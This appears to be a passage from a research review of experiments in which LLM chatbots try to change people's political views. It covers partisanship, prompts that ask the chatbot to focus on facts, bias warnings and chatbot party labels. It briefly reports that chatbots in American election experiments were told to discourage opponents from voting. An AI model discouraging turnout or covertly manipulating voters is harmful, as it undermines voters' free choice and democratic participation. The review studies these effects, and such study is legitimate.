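That claim is too strong. The results do rule out the extreme view that opponents ignore evidence, because strong opponents in Massachusetts moved about 15 points relative to a control group. But Taber and Lodge never held that view, and people can discount an argument and still be moved by it. To show that no discounting occurred, the researchers would need to know how far the same arguments move people who have room to change their views and no reason to resist. The no-facts result doesn't show this because it averages supporters and opponents together.

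In an exploratory analysis, Lin and colleagues used causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches for characteristics associated with larger or smaller treatment effects. Politically involved people moved less, which fits what Taber and Lodge expected, and people who trusted AI moved more. The effects were still significant among the highly involved and among people who distrusted AI. Involved people may defend their views harder, or they may have heard the arguments before.

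### Why was the American effect so small?

Prior exposure is also the authors' first explanation for why the gap in the United States was less than a third of that in Canada or Poland. American voters already knew a great deal about Trump and somewhat less about Harris. This agrees with Broockman and Kalla's finding that people are more persuadable about candidates they know less about. The authors also mention the difference between two-party and multi-party elections.

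The third explanation came from Nai and Vargiu, who pointed out that the American AIs gave a candidate's opponents a mixed message by promoting the candidate while discouraging them from voting. The Canadian AIs no longer tried to lower turnout, and the effect there was much larger, but the two elections differed in so many other ways that the comparison can't show whether the change in instructions mattered. Another referee raised political polarization as a possible reason. If polarization explains the smaller American effect, partisanship does limit persuasion, by making voters of both parties harder to persuade. Testing for an interaction between party and treatment within one country wouldn't detect that kind of limit.

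Partisanship could also limit persuasion before a conversation starts. A referee objected that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. The authors agreed and added that campaigns would struggle to get opposing voters to talk to their chatbots.

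## Later chatbot experiments: direction of argument and perceived bias

In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, answers changed most among voters whose AI argued against the candidate they supported, but there was no neutral group to confirm that persuasion was the reason. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) included a control group, and every chatbot in its second study argued against the participant's view.

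That study, conducted in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and covered two proposals. One would raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and the other would make illegal immigrants eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Participants first chose a side, with no neutral option. Supporters then talked with a chatbot that argued against the proposal, and opponents talked with one that argued for it. The control group of 1,224 people watched an unrelated video instead.

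### Liberal and conservative arguments

The main outcome was a yes-or-no measure. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers counted any support for the policy as 1 and opposition or indifference as 0. An effect of 0.262 therefore means that the chatbot shifted the share of supporters by 26.2 percentage points compared with the control group. These are the effects for the two issues combined:

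| Model | Toward the liberal position | Toward the conservative position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.262 | 0.118 |
| GPT-5 | 0.209 | 0.119 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.207 | 0.095 |
| Grok 4 | 0.169 | 0.079 |

The chatbots persuaded people who opposed their position whether they argued for the liberal or the conservative side, but all four models had larger effects when arguing for the liberal side. This looks like the reverse of the party gap in Bai and colleagues' experiments, where strong Republicans moved less.

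However, most of the asymmetry comes from one issue. On college tuition, the liberal arguments had effects of 0.19 to 0.31 and the conservative ones only 0.05 to 0.09. On the minimum wage, the gap was no more than 0.04 for any model, which is smaller than its standard error. When the researchers used the full five-point scale instead, the minimum wage gap reversed:

| Model | Yes or no: for the increase | Yes or no: against | Five-point scale: for the increase | Five-point scale: against |
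|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.201 | 0.162 | 0.409 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5 | 0.175 | 0.140 | 0.520 | 0.690 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.152 | 0.134 | 0.476 | 0.616 |
| Grok 4 | 0.133 | 0.102 | 0.316 | 0.558 |

The two measures can give different results because someone who goes from "strongly agree" to "agree" moves a full point on the scale without changing sides. Average support for the increase was about 4.1 out of 5 before the conversations, so many supporters could probably weaken their view a good deal and still count as supporters.

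Chen and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the asymmetry. LLMs may be better at arguing for the Democratic position, people with conservative positions may be easier to persuade, survey-takers on the recruitment platform Prolific may be unusual, or the result may be specific to the two issues studied.

The study can't distinguish among these explanations because each participant heard only the argument against their own view of in-state tuition. A stronger liberal argument and more persuadable opponents would therefore produce the same data. Randomly assigning undecided people to one argument or the other would help show whether the liberal argument was stronger, but the study included no undecided people.

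It's also unclear how many of the people who moved in the liberal direction were Republicans. Participants rated Kamala Harris more favorably than Donald Trump on average, yet they leaned slightly against in-state tuition. Some of the opponents were therefore probably Democrats, who heard the chatbot defend their own party's usual position. If party loyalty helped to persuade them, the tuition result could still be consistent with Bai and colleagues' result.

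Results from Argyle and colleagues give some outside support to the explanation based on issues. They also had an LLM argue against people's positions, and they report results by prior attitude but not by party. People with liberal positions moved further toward the conservative side on teachers' political views than on immigration. This comparison is imprecise because the education study had only 49 to 68 people with liberal positions in each condition. Argyle and colleagues add that they can't tell whether GPT-4 made better arguments on one issue or people held firmer views on the other.

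Still, people with liberal views on immigration were relatively hard to persuade in both experiments. Argyle and colleagues cite earlier research that found more moral conviction and less flexibility in liberals' views on immigration. If that explains the resistance, the limit comes from strong prior beliefs about a particular issue, not from being a Democrat.

### How much further do opponents move?

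Chen and colleagues' chatbots never argued for a position the participant already held, so their study can't show whether opponents move more than supporters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues provide better evidence in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom, using a politically balanced set of positions.

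The conversations raised agreement with the AI's position by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training raised agreement by 15.9 points overall and by 26.1 points among those who had initially disagreed. The article doesn't break down the results by party.

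The control group makes regression to the mean an unlikely explanation, but the ceiling effect remains a possible one. Suppose that half of the participants initially disagreed and averaged 25 on the scale, while the other half averaged 75. An overall effect of 9.4 points would then mean that the second half moved 3.6 points. The opponents would have moved about four times as many points, but they would have covered 20 percent of the distance to the top of the scale, compared with 14 percent for everyone else. The result is strong evidence that disagreement doesn't prevent persuasion, but much weaker evidence that it makes people more persuadable.

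Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AIs persuade better when given information about the person. Depending on the experiment, the model received the participant's initial position and reasons, or these plus details such as ideology and party. Personalization added only 0.43 points on average. The researchers take this as support for theories in which different people respond to messages in much the same way. The result suggests that Labour and Conservative voters, for example, don't need very different arguments, but it doesn't rule out that one group moves less than the other in response to every argument.

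### More facts don't always help

Lin and colleagues used the persuasive power of facts as evidence against motivated reasoning, so it matters whether other studies find the same effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model told to focus on facts and evidence was 27 percent more persuasive than one simply told to be persuasive (10.6 points compared with 8.3).

Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt and found no overall benefit. Its average effect was 0.140 on the minimum wage, compared with 0.137 for a plain prompt, and 0.158 on tuition, compared with 0.184. The results differed greatly between models. The information prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 0.174 to 0.203 and Grok 4's from 0.104 to 0.137, but lowered GPT-5's from 0.204 to 0.110.

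This result weakens the case that opponents are persuaded mainly by the amount of information they receive. It is still consistent with the finding that AIs become less persuasive when they can't use facts, because a model with a plain prompt already uses some evidence, and asking for more may crowd out something else that works.

In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations on their use of ten persuasive strategies. Attitudes changed less in conversations where the chatbot challenged or rebutted the participant more. This could mean that confrontation provokes resistance, or that stubborn participants give a chatbot more to rebut.

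In one condition, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 conduct a "motivational interview", which asks people about their own experiences and competing beliefs without introducing new arguments. They did this partly to avoid provoking people into defending their views. This approach was often the least persuasive, and it had no significant effect on immigration views, which suggests that defensiveness was not the main obstacle to persuasion.

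### Warning people that the chatbot is against their party

Partisanship could also limit persuasion if people see the messenger as politically biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* with 2,144 Americans between December 17, 2025, and January 4, 2026. Each participant agreed at least moderately with one of six claims that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, then tried to change the participant's mind over three rounds of conversation.

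The researchers randomly assigned what people saw beforehand. One group saw a blank waiting screen. Another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party, so Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a right-wing one. The last group read the same partisan warning along with facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They also saw a photograph of Altman with a politician from the other party, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans and Donald Trump for Democrats.

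Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one. The longer warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40). The share of people who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. The general warning made almost no difference, so the partisan warnings did more than remind people that AI can be wrong.

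The 28 percent figure may be too low. All participants initially agreed with a misconception, so some of the 1.20-point drop could be regression to the mean. If regression accounted for 0.30 points in each group, the persuasive effect would be 0.90 points without a warning and 0.56 with the longer one, a reduction of 38 percent. The 0.34-point difference between the groups would not change.

Among people who read no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. Among those who read a partisan warning, the parties did not differ significantly. The longer warning reduced persuasion somewhat more among Democrats, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.40). DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no significant difference between strong partisans and people with weaker ties to their party, or between people who disliked the other party more and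 those who disliked it less.

These comparisons could easily have missed real differences. The average effect of the longer warning was 0.22 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.056. The standard error of an interaction is about twice as large, so the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a party difference as big as the average effect. The comparisons also measure how much the warning affected each party, not which party the chatbot persuaded more.

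### Did the warning trigger motivated reasoning?

DiGiuseppe and Robison used another model to compare transcripts in pairs and judge which participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. After the longer warning, people wrote and argued more, with little sign that they disengaged or dismissed the arguments. The researchers consider this pattern closest to what motivated reasoning predicts, and it resembles how Taber and Lodge's students responded to unwelcome arguments.

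But people who only want to be accurate should also be more critical of a source after learning that it may be biased. Warning some people that the chatbot favored *their own* party would help distinguish the two motives. People trying to be accurate should discount that chatbot too, while people defending their party would have less reason to. The experiment had no such group, so it shows that perceived partisanship limits persuasion but not why.

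Most people in the group that read no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. If that was also true of participants in earlier chatbot experiments, those experiments measured persuasion by a chatbot few people saw as partisan. They could therefore overestimate how persuasive chatbots would be if politicians regularly accused them of taking sides. Even so, more than two-thirds of the change remained after the longer warning.

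Knowing that the messenger is an AI seems to matter much less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by 12.6 points after a conversation with an unlabeled chatbot and by 13.1 points when the chatbot had an AI label. The data ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, even though nearly everyone remembered seeing the label. According to the paper's full title, disclosing persuasive *intent* does reduce persuasion. People may therefore care more about what a messenger is trying to do than about whether it is an AI.

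### Giving the chatbot a party

A warning about bias suggests both that the messenger belongs to the other side and that its arguments are unreliable. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the chatbot's party and its position separately. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue that mattered to them and described their view. They then had up to four exchanges with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

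Before the conversations, participants rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the other party on a 100-point scale. Compared with participants whose chatbot shared both their party and their view, this gap fell by 5.3 points among those whose chatbot belonged to the other party but agreed with them, and by 3.1 points among those whose chatbot belonged to their own party but disagreed. The same two kinds of conversation also reduced the perceived distance between the parties on the issue, by 9.6 and 4.6 points respectively.

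People's own positions did not change significantly in any condition. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a summary of their own statement, and measured whether the ratings moved toward or away from the middle of the scale. A person whose rating fell from 90 to 80, for example, would count as having become more moderate.

In principle, this design is well suited to testing whether people discount a messenger from the other party. If they do, a disagreeing chatbot from their own party should persuade them more than one from the other party. But neither chatbot measurably persuaded people, so there was no persuasion for the party label to reduce.

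The chatbots may have failed to persuade for several reasons. Participants chose the issue they discussed and may have had firm views on it. The chatbot's role was to represent a civil partisan with a particular opinion, not to be as persuasive as possible. About a quarter of participants also failed the check on whether they had understood the chatbot's position.

Among Democrats, both kinds of unexpected conversation significantly reduced the gap in warmth and the perceived distance between the parties. Among Republicans, only the agreeing chatbot from the other party did. This analysis was exploratory and doesn't establish that Democrats and Republicans respond differently. At least four weeks later, almost all the effects had disappeared.

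*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) also studies feelings toward the other party. In the experiment, 572 Democrats and 497 Republicans talked with a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot either represented a typical member of the other party, so that participants could learn how that side thinks about immigration, or debated with them about cats and dogs. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a fall in hostility would not show that anyone had accepted the other side's arguments.

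Kim and colleagues' participants were most satisfied when the chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. Those who talked with a disagreeing chatbot from the other party were the least willing to discuss politics with that party again, scoring 0.82 points lower on a five-point scale than the most satisfied group. Outside an experiment, many of them might end the conversation.
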